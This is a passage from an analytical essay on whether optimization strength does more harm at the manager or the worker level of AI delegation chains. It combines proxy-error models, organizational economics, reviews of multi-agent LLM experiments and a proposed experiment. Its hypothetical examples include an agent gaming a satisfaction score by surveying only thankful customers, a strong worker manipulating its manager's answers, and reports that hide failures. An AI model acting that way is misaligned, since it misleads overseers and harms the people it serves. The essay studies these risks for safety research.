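| Manager 0.2, worker 0.1 | −168.5 | −228.5 |
| Manager 0.1, worker 0.2 | 46 | −194 |

In a single line of delegation, strength is more dangerous at the bottom. In every row, the strong worker does worse than the strong manager, because both errors affect the worker and only one affects the manager. A misreading, however, is more dangerous at the top. Doubling the manager's angle worsens the outcome by 216 whichever layer is strong, while doubling the worker's angle has almost no effect if the worker is weak. People who argue about top and bottom often confuse these two results.

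### Narrow jobs and better readers

The usual reply is that a company can limit what a strong worker is allowed to do. If the worker's permissions keep it from moving more than 25 units, its ability to move 110 does no damage. Darapaneni and colleagues' rule that authority never widens from one hop to the next serves the same purpose, because it keeps any later loss within the scope the principal first granted.

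This works when the company narrows what the worker can do, but much less well when it only narrows the goal it gives the worker. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary ways of making money but would destroy the world. Permissions also don't correct the misreading. In the handover experiments, checks on authorization sharply reduced forbidden actions, but the handover documents were as degraded as before, so a worker could still pursue the wrong thing by permitted means.

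A capable worker may also interpret instructions more accurately, which would undermine the premise that errors accumulate. For a worker at the bottom of a long chain, however, access to the original request helps far more than skill at reading the last message. In the four-layer chain with e = 0.1, a worker that understands its instructions perfectly removes only its own error. The other three remain, and the best distance rises from 25 to 33. If the worker instead hears the objective from the owner and misreads it by the usual 0.1, the best distance is 100.

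### What a message has lost

Information theory has a general version of this point, the data-processing inequality. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between language models. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

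Their proof that a reader of the message M can't do better than someone who has C needs no information theory. For any rule for choosing an answer from M, someone who has C could write the same message, apply the rule to it, and be right exactly as often. So the best rule for C is at least as good as the best rule for M.

Suppose the owner wants one of four things, all equally likely, and the manager's message only narrows them down to two. The worker will pursue the right one half the time at best. Drawing a thousand candidates instead of ten won't change this, and when the worker is wrong, the extra search takes it further in the wrong direction. This is a strong argument for putting someone at the top who interprets the owner well, but it doesn't show that the top should also search hard.

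The inequality compares ideal readers, but real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this with a damaged version of C. The inequality doesn't rank the message below the damaged context, so a manager's clear summary may serve a worker better than the long original. The related advice in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) is to spend computing power first on the model that writes the summary, then on the one that reads it.

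A worker can also ask. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, split an agent's chance of failure into two parts:

V(H) + e(H)

Here H is everything the agent has received, V(H) is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve with it, and e(H) is the extra failure from using it badly. (This e is unrelated to the angle.) Thinking longer about the same reports can reduce only e(H), while going back to the source can also reduce V(H).

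In one of their models, two providers must offer the same time slot. If the reports leave h equally likely slots and the planner may make q checks, it succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/h. With ten slots, the maximum is 10 per cent without checks and 50 per cent with four. Their agents report upwards to a coordinator, but the same reasoning applies to a worker with an ambiguous instruction.

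What a good message contains also depends on whether the recipient can ask questions. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for one. For each appointment, a specialist can report whether one named provider is free or whether any provider is free. The two reports are equally short and accurate. The report on the named provider sometimes completes the plan at once. The report on any provider doesn't give a name, but if the answer is yes, the coordinator knows which record to open. A manager should therefore sometimes write different instructions when workers can ask questions.

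Asking works less well when the layers differ greatly in ability, which is the case at issue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large gaps in experience and authority impede communication and lead to errors. A weak worker may not question a strong manager, and the manager may wrongly assume the worker understands.

When the worker is strong and the manager is weak, the problem is the manager's answers to the worker's questions. Demski and Garrabrant compare a powerful AI system to an adult trying to help a toddler. The adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the questions carefully. If a strong worker scores its questions by how easy the answers make its job, asking the manager can itself introduce error.

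### One manager and many workers

So far, each manager has had one worker. In most organizations a manager has several, and this is the best reason to think that strength does more harm at the top. The manager's misreading affects all the workers' output, whereas the workers' own misreadings may partly cancel.

Suppose a manager directs m workers, everyone's angle is e, and the harm depends on the average sideways movement. The squared angle of the average is then e²(1 + 1/m). With e = 0.1, the best distance is 50 for one worker and 91 for ten. Adding more workers never raises it above 100, because the manager's error sets that limit.

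Errors cancel only if they are independent and the harm depends on their total. Workers that are copies of one model probably share most of their errors. If ten workers annoy customers in ten different ways, the harms don't cancel, because each customer still experiences one of them in full. Optimization also creates errors that averaging doesn't remove. In the Gaussian chain, a worker that takes the best of 1,000 options has a shortfall of 1.32, because it tends to pick options it overrates. The average shortfall across a hundred such workers is also 1.32.

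Branching can still reverse the answer. Suppose there are a hundred workers, angles of 0.1, λ = 1, harm that falls on each branch separately, and one model that moves 300 units. As a worker, the model carries two errors and produces a value of 300 − 900 = −600 in its own branch. As the manager, it carries one error and produces 300 − 450 = −150 per branch, but its choice applies to all hundred branches, so the total is −15,000. The strong manager therefore does more harm overall than the strong worker, despite doing less per branch. If the company upgraded every worker instead of one, the total would be −60,000. Claims about top and bottom therefore have to specify whether they compare individual agents or whole layers.

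Economists have studied the same multiplication as a benefit. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) models firms in which a manager's ability affects the productivity of everyone further down the chain of command. Promoting a more able person to the top raises output by more than the difference in ability, which helps explain why the best managers earn very large salaries and run disproportionately large firms. Managers in Rosen's model don't misread the objective, but if one did, the same chain of command would spread the mistake.

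Control loss works against this. In the simplest version of the model in Williamson (1967), *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, each manager has s subordinates and each layer keeps a fraction a of its superior's intentions. A firm with n layers then produces

(as)^(n−1)

With ten subordinates per manager, four layers and a = 0.9, output is 729 instead of 1,000. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) reviews later attempts to explain where a comes from. In Yingyi Qian's 1994 version, the layers' efforts are multiplied together. If three layers each work at 0.9, the firm gets 73 per cent of its potential output, and cutting any one layer's effort to 0.3 reduces this to 24 per cent. Position matters only for individuals, since output falls by less than 1 per cent if one worker in a hundred cuts their effort to 0.3, but by two thirds if the person at the top does.

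Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss need not limit a firm at all. In their model, supervisors matter only because they make the people below them work, and an owner can repeat an arrangement that works for one layer as often as necessary. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the result and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Mookherjee regards the result as robust to many realistic changes, and objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's effort should affect output except by making subordinates work. For delegation with misreadings, Qian's assumption seems closer to the truth, because a manager who picks the wrong target changes the result even if every worker below is diligent.

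### The call centre

Gottwald and Braun compare placements directly in their call-centre example. The 24 kinds of call belong to three topics, each with two subcategories of four calls. The best answer to a call scores 1, an answer meant for another call in the same subcategory scores 0.85, one meant for a call in the topic's other subcategory scores 0.7, and any other answer scores 0.

These scores make the choice of topic very valuable. Random answers average 0.26. If the first agent identifies the topic, which takes about 1.6 bits, random answers within that topic average 0.79. Choosing perfectly within the topic takes another 3 bits and adds only 0.21. Without knowledge of the topic, the same 3 bits raise the average from 0.26 to 0.33.

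With 1.6 bits for the first agent and 0.1 for each of the other nine, a strict hierarchy performed best among the arrangements compared. One agent chose the topic, three chose the subcategory and six gave the answers. When the first agent had only 1 bit and a second had 0.5, the strict hierarchy performed worse than a design in which two agents sorted each call independently.

The clearest evidence that the top matters comes from a hierarchy in which the first agent had 0.4 bits, the three agents below it had 2.6 bits each and the last six had 0.4 bits each. In a rigid version, each second-level agent could pass a call only to its own two subordinates. If the first agent sent a call about the internet to the telephone branch, the agent there couldn't correct the mistake, however able it was. In a looser version, second-level agents could pass calls to any of the six, and the best policy was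 to ignore the first agent and let the second level do all the sorting. A weak first agent therefore did lasting damage only where the structure prevented others from working around it.

Two designs with a bottleneck did considerably worse. In one, only the first agent heard the customer. In the other, several agents heard the customer but a single agent had to choose every answer. A wider comparison tested designs with up to three steps and ten agents, using twelve scoring tables and many ways of distributing ability. In the best group of designs, every agent could see the original request, and the top six designs were all strict hierarchies. In the worst group, the agents who chose the final action never saw the request. Gottwald and Braun warn that the best design depends heavily on each agent's exact limits and that most of their agents had equal abilities.

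Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, study a system with one selector and several experts, and give each level its own resource parameter. They observe that choosing the right expert takes a lot of processing power. As its parameter approaches zero, the selector can no longer match problems to experts. Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, extend the design to assign whole families of tasks.

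All the agents in this line of work share one true utility, so extra strength can be wasted but can't be turned against the principal. The results therefore show where strength helps most, and bear on harm only indirectly. So much depends on the selector that its job is valuable, but this also means a selector with the wrong objective would do a lot of damage.

### Weak workers and errors that travel up

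A weak worker may limit the harm from a strong manager, because the manager still needs someone to carry out its plans. Suppose the tactic that scores highest on the worker's proxy is disastrous for the owner. An ordinary attempt produces this tactic one time in 10,000 under the usual target, but one time in 100 under an odd target that a strong manager has found. The table gives the chance that the worker ends up using the tactic.

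| | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Odd target | 1% | 9.6% | Almost 100% |

A strong manager with a worker that tries once causes the disaster 1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for an ordinary manager with a worker that tries a thousand times. When a strong manager has a worker that tries a thousand times, the disaster is almost certain, which a reader would not expect from either figure alone.

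Weak workers at the bottom protect the owner from a manager's bad plan only if the plan takes skill to carry out. For example, a manager may order workers to withhold refunds until the customer gives a top mark, and even the least capable worker can do that.

Errors also travel upwards, which complicates both cases. Williamson's control loss covers reports to the top as well as instructions from it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives an example from AI search systems. A lead model assigns a second model to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website, but the second model can't open the page because the site bars automated visitors. Unless the second model's report states this explicitly, the lead model never receives the reason the figure is missing.

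A strong worker can do worse than omit a failure. It can cause the kind of harm that people expect from strength at the top. Suppose it raises its survey average by asking only thankful customers. The manager sees the high average, concludes that the target works and gives it to every other branch, so the worker's error spreads to them all.

The organization chart may therefore not show which layer is on top. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) discusses Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A system that draws up the list of options can gain real authority even though a manager approves every decision. A modeller should then treat the worker's choice of what to report as an upper-layer choice, and treat the error in it as shared by everyone.

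Review should reduce errors, but economists disagree about how much. Marris and Mueller assumed that effective monitoring could shrink errors as a message passes along the chain. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. That is correct if the reviewer sees only the copy, but a reviewer who checks with the owner can remove an error that arose several layers earlier. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want at least one agent in every chain to check against an independent source.

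The reviewer must also be willing to report what it finds. Mookherjee describes a model by Tirole in which a worker bribes a supervisor to suppress evidence. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence, but must then pay a cautious supervisor extra for the risk and give the worker weaker incentives.

### Dividing a fixed KL budget

A developer might limit the total divergence of a chain and then decide how much each layer may use. For Gaussian errors, the best division follows from the earlier square-root bound. With a budget of Kᵢ nats, layer i can raise its proxy score by √(2Kᵢ(1 + vᵢ)), where vᵢ is the variance of its error. Of this rise, a share of 1/(1 + vᵢ) is real. If the layer's choice has weight wᵢ in the true score, the true gain is

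wᵢ√(2Kᵢ/(1 + vᵢ))

At the best division, moving a little of the budget from one layer to another changes nothing, so the gain from an extra nat must be the same everywhere. Differentiating with respect to Kᵢ gives wᵢ/√(2Kᵢ(1 + vᵢ)). This is equal for all the layers when

Kᵢ is proportional to wᵢ²/(1 + vᵢ)

In the two-layer chain with error variances of 0.25 and 0.5, the manager should get 55 per cent of the budget and the worker 45 per cent. Using best-of-1,000 in one layer and best-of-10 in the other takes 7.3 nats and 1,010 samples. Using best-of-100 in both takes slightly fewer nats and only 200 samples, and it raises the true gain to 4.29, higher than with either uneven split. Because returns diminish within each layer, concentrating strength in one layer is wasteful when the weights are similar.

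Branching gives the manager more weight. If the manager's plan adds its value to each of ten branches, the manager's weight is 10 and each worker's is 1. The manager should then get 92 per cent of the total. In Rosen's model, firms put their talent at the top for much the same reason.

When optimization can do harm, the measured curves are a better guide. Suppose each layer adds αᵢ√Kᵢ − βᵢKᵢ to the true score, which is the best-of-n curve written in terms of K. Setting the gain from an extra nat equal to a common value μ (mu) gives

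√Kᵢ = αᵢ / (2(βᵢ + μ))

where μ is chosen so that the layers use up the budget. If the budget is large enough for every layer to reach its peak, μ is zero and the rest should stay unspent.

For example, let α be 1 for both layers, and let β be 0.125 for the manager and 0.25 for the worker, which receives a more distorted objective.

| Budget in nats | Manager | Worker | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
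| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 5.75 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 3.00 |

The best split of a small budget is almost even, because the harm terms have little effect at that size. The manager's best share grows with the budget and reaches 80 per cent at 20 nats. A bad split also does more damage as the budget grows. At 20 nats, giving the whole budget to the manager produces a true gain of 1.97, while giving it all to the worker leaves the owner 0.53 worse off than with no optimization.

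The calculation assumes that the layers' gains add together and that a strong manager's unusual instructions don't raise the worker's β. If the true score depends only on the layers' total divergence, how that total is divided among them makes no difference, and the developer can only limit the total.

### When each answer holds

Strength does more harm at the bottom of a single line of delegation when the worker sees only the last message, has wide permissions and can go well beyond the best distance for the errors it has inherited. An AI agent that gets a long task and broad access to tools from another agent fits this description. Letting the worker check the original request reduces the danger, and tightly limiting its actions can remove most of it.

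A strong manager is more dangerous than a strong worker when its decision binds many branches and workers can carry out a bad plan with ordinary effort. Having many workers helps little if they are copies of one model or can't refuse to act on a decision that someone else should make. In such a chain, the manager needs to be the model that best understands instructions, but a developer has good reason to limit how hard the manager searches among unusual plans.

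If the errors are Gaussian and unrelated to the true score, strength does no harm at the top or the bottom, and it is best placed where the choices matter most. A developer who doesn't know what kind of errors the chain has can strengthen one layer at a time and measure the owner's score.

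## Experiments that vary the strength of managers and workers

One test is to compare a chain that has a strong manager and weak workers with one that has a weak manager and strong workers. Several groups of researchers have run similar experiments with language models. They disagree about which level matters more, perhaps because managers and workers divided the work differently in each experiment. Most measured how often a team completed its task, which is only indirect evidence about what happens when an agent misreads its objective.

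### Web research by mixed teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In their centralized teams, an orchestrator (the manager) divides a task among three subagents (the workers), reads their findings and can assign them more work, for up to five rounds. Most teams used a single model, but a smaller experiment mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require agents to combine information from several websites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

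| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | Weak orchestrator, strong subagents | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

On a 100-question version of the benchmark, strong subagents helped more than a strong orchestrator in all three families, but only by two to five questions, with a standard error of 6 or 7 questions. If there were no true difference, all three families would still favor the same side by chance one time in four. At success rates near 40 per cent, an experiment would need roughly 1,500 questions per team to detect a true gap of 5 percentage points four times out of five.

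The paper is poor evidence that weakening an orchestrator can improve a team, because it reports two different scores for the all-strong Claude team. One chart puts that team at 32 per cent, 10 points below the team with a weak orchestrator, but the table of mixed teams puts it at 43 per cent, one point above. On average, mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 points worse than all-strong ones.

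Mixing strong and weak agents worked better in teams without an orchestrator, where three agents debate and then vote. These mixed teams scored 2 points higher on average than their all-strong equivalents, probably because strong agents can outvote a weak one, whereas no other agent in a centralized team does the orchestrator's job.

### Reasoning at one level only

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that the orchestrator mattered more than the subagents. They combined Qwen3 orchestrators of 8 and 32 billion parameters with Qwen3 subagents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion. Each subagent either searched the web, ran code or read files. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that mostly require such tools, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned at length before acting answered 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 per cent of the questions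 correctly with small, medium and large subagents. Without that reasoning, the figures were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3 per cent.

They also used the 8-billion-parameter model at both levels and turned on lengthy reasoning separately for each level. This comes closest to varying the strength of one level while holding everything else fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GAIA and three other benchmarks.

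| Who reasons at length | GAIA | GPQA (science) | AIME (mathematics) | MuSiQue (multi-step search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Subagents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |

Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits these systems more than execution does. But the biggest gains came where the orchestrator stopped delegating. On the mathematics problems, an orchestrator that reasoned at length never called a subagent, and on the science questions the number of calls fell from 72 to 5. On MuSiQue, where the team still had to search, reasoning helped as much in the subagents as in the orchestrator. The best evidence for their conclusion comes from GAIA, where reasoning in the orchestrator beat reasoning in the subagents by 12 questions out of 165.

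Longer reasoning sometimes made the orchestrator worse. The orchestrator wrote searches designed to confirm its existing assumptions, or treated a source as unavailable without trying to open it. These cases resemble the harm people expect from a strong manager with a wrong idea, though the paper only gives examples and doesn't report how often they occurred.

The division of labour may explain why the two studies' results differ. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, subagents took several steps on their own in each round. In Żywot and colleagues' experiments, a subagent received one short task, replied once and kept no memory of earlier steps. Strength may help most at whichever level does most of the reasoning, but neither study tested this.

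### A strong manager with a weak worker

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and GPT-5-mini as the weak one. The tasks were 200 real bug reports from Python projects, and a solution counted only if the project's tests passed. The manager could read and write text but couldn't open the code. It told the worker what to investigate, wrote a plan from the worker's reports and reviewed the result. Each task allowed up to three attempts.

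A strong model managing a weak one solved 62 per cent of the tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the strong model alone and 51 per cent for the weak model alone. When the strong model only reviewed finished work, the pair solved 53 per cent, so most of the gain over the weak model alone came from directing the weak model's work.

On a subset of 50 tasks, a weak manager with a weak worker solved 21, while the weak model alone solved 22. Liu notes that identical set-ups can vary by 10 percentage points on small subsets, which is five tasks here. Replacing the weak manager with the strong one, while keeping the same weak worker, raised the number of solved tasks from 21 to 32, which is a more informative difference.

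The weak manager wrote convincing plans that missed the cause of the bug, and the worker followed them faithfully. A plan's form can be a poor guide to its quality in other systems too. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, as an orchestrator, scored 80 per cent for structural similarity but completed only 30 per cent of tasks.

Liu did not test a strong worker with either a weak or a strong manager. The results show that a strong manager helped when the worker was weak. They don't show whether giving the same strength to the worker instead would have helped more, or what a strong worker does with bad instructions.

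The manager and worker also differed in what they could access. In early trials on five tasks, Liu let the manager open the code, and the team solved one task at most. The manager would read a file and declare the bug already fixed. When the manager had no access to the code, the team solved two tasks, and it solved three once the manager could ask for further investigation. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the effect of a manager's strength can depend on what the manager can access.

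Liu also tested how closely the worker should follow the plan. Workers who had to follow it exactly solved 26 of 50 tasks, often failing when the manager was wrong about the code. Workers free to use their own judgement solved 27, and tended to make changes nobody had requested. Liu got the best result, 32, by giving workers freedom on the first attempt and exact corrections afterwards. In terms of the chain, a worker who follows the plan strictly passes on the manager's error, while a worker with freedom adds its own. The first attempt gives the manager information to correct the plan.

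### One weak agent in a chain of five

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, studied a longer chain. Five agents worked in order as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester to write the computer game Snake. The researchers replaced one agent at a time with a weaker model, ran each team about ten times, and scored each program on six required functions.

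With a weak engineer, the team completed none of the functions. With a weak agent in any other role, it completed fewer functions but still finished some. The engineer writes the code, so weakness did the most damage near the bottom of this team. This doesn't show where extra strength would be dangerous, because a role can be essential without being a likely source of harm.

When several agents were weak, their effects multiplied, as in the constant-loss formula but with a different loss for each position. This rule fitted the results well for this one simple task. Xu and colleagues also found that some teams slightly too weak for the job wrote a lot of code that didn't work. These teams looked efficient when measured by the text they generated per line of code.

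### Managers and workers from different families

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* by Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), five agents play a game in which each receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the five. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it puts in, so a selfish agent keeps everything. But if all five give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

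One agent is the manager, which sees what everyone gave and can punish or reward them. In one experiment, a manager from one model family supervised four workers from another. Each of the six pairings played two games of 20 rounds.

| Manager | Workers | How often workers gave anything | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
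| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 93% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91% | 13.4 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers' model determines whether they cooperate, while the manager affects how much they give. The first conclusion depends on counting any contribution above zero as cooperation, so giving one token counts as much as giving twenty. Their other results suggest that the manager also affects whether workers cooperate. Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time under other models, but only 56 to 76 per cent of the time when the manager was also Qwen.

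The manager greatly affected how much workers gave. Claude workers gave half as much under Qwen as under Grok. The managers did not punish or reward anyone in any of the six pairings, so the difference probably came from what they said, the example they set or the possibility of punishment.

This experiment compares model families, not stronger and weaker versions of the same agent. The instructions also tell every agent to maximize its own earnings, so a worker who gives nothing has understood its objective. The game therefore models conflicting interests better than it models misunderstood objectives.

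*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies a related game in which agents draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust, and one agent has more power than the others. In one version, the models reasoned accurately about every skill the game required, but the dominant agent's behavior kept most groups from sustaining the resource.

### What the experiments count as an error

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 when agents work separately and 4.4 when an orchestrator checks their work. These figures estimate, from the text the agents generate, how much extra work results from failures of coordination, so they aren't direct evidence about amplification in a chain.

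The paper also has a simpler measure, which divides a team's failure rate by that of a single agent. On average, a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time and a team of separate agents 63.0 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. By this measure, Kim and colleagues put the amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. The larger estimates had no statistically significant relationship with success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams. The comparison also varies whether an orchestrator checks the work, not how strong the orchestrator is.

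Success rates, like win rates, count harmless and disastrous failures alike, so they can't show whether the principal ended up worse off than before. The web questions and bug reports also come with definite correct answers or tests, which leave less room for misreading than an instruction such as "improve customer satisfaction".

Such tasks are also easier to check. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) points out that a manager can check a short answer with little effort, but that most people use manager agents for open-ended work with no answer key. Its experiment varies the manager's authority, not strength. In one version the manager can reject work and demand a revision up to twice, and in the other it can only comment. The paper describes existing evidence on such teams as contradictory.

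None of these experiments measures how far each level drifts from what the principal wanted. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the familiar figure of a 3 per cent loss per hop for a conceptual model and did not measure it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) measures drift from a user's intent, but in conversations where the user revises the request. Agents did worse after revisions than with a clean request, and one common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. Conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions caused much less trouble, so length alone doesn't explain the drift. A study of delegation would need a similar control, because adding a manager also adds text for the worker to read.

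### Strength as a name or a score

Most of these studies represent strength by model name. Kim and colleagues also use the Intelligence Index, which combines scores from tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. On this index, GPT-5 nano, the weak model in one of their mixed teams, scores 59, higher than the 55 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strong model in another.

Equal scores don't guarantee equal performance either. Three later models all scored 75 on the index, but working alone they answered 45, 36 and 34 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Across all six benchmarks, the correlation between the index and a model's average success as a single agent was only 0.45. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead give each model a separate Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess) for each role. They assume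 that as a model's general Elo rating increases, its rating in a role is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. They call the general rating they use an imperfect proxy.

Replacing GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 as a subagent may improve reading, searching and reach, and a rating or a model name can't separate the three. If better reading raises the success rate by 10 points and harder searching lowers it by 4, the experiment records only the net gain of 6 points. A higher success rate after an upgrade is therefore consistent with either answer about where optimization does harm.

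### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would use the same model, with the same tools, as both manager and worker, so that reading and reach stay fixed while search varies. The manager would use best-of-n to choose an instruction, and the worker would use it to choose a reply to a customer. Each would have its own sample count of 1, 4, 16 or 64, which corresponds to a divergence of at most 0, 0.64, 1.84 or 3.17 nats.

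The researchers would also need a true objective that neither agent can see. They could simulate customers with known problems and give each reply a positive score if it solves the problem, zero if it changes nothing and a negative score if it leaves the company or the customer worse off. Negative scores would let them tell a harmful chain from a useless one.

They would then add a misreading to the scoring, such as a bonus for any reply that promises a refund, whether or not the customer is due one. Because they choose the bonus, they know the interpretive error exactly. A misreading at the top would go into both scorers, since the worker inherits it, while one at the bottom would go only into the worker's scorer. The four versions would have no misreading, one at the top, one at the bottom, or a separate one at each level. Combining these with the sixteen combinations of sample counts gives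 64 conditions.

The experiment can reuse the same generated text in every condition. For each of 200 tasks, the model could write 64 instructions and 64 replies to each instruction, or 819,200 replies in total. The researchers would score every reply once on the true objective and once with each scorer. The ranking formula used to calibrate a single layer then gives the expected result for every sample count up to 64. To test a new misreading, the researchers would only need to score the same replies again.

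The manager could score an instruction by averaging its own scores for the replies to it, which models a manager that expects an ordinary worker. It could instead expect a worker that picks the best of 64 replies, which might lead it to choose quite different instructions.

The planted misreading has to be common enough for the search to find. If one reply in 100 wrongly promises a refund, a batch of 64 has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and a dangerous scorer could easily look safe in the experiment.

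The most useful comparison would cover four settings: neither the manager nor the worker searches hard, only the manager does, only the worker does, or both do. Suppose the average true scores are 0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 respectively (invented figures). If the separate gains added up, the score when both search hard would be 1.8, which is 1.5 higher than the 0.3 observed. An experiment that strengthened only the manager or only the worker at a time would miss this shortfall, and its results might lead researchers to strengthen both.

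Later versions could put ten workers under each manager, or give one level a payment tool to vary its reach. They could also replace sampling with training, which can push an executor much further from its base policy. A chain that showed no harm in this experiment might therefore still fail with heavily trained agents. A planted bonus is simpler than most natural misunderstandings, so researchers would also want to repeat the test with errors that models make unprompted.
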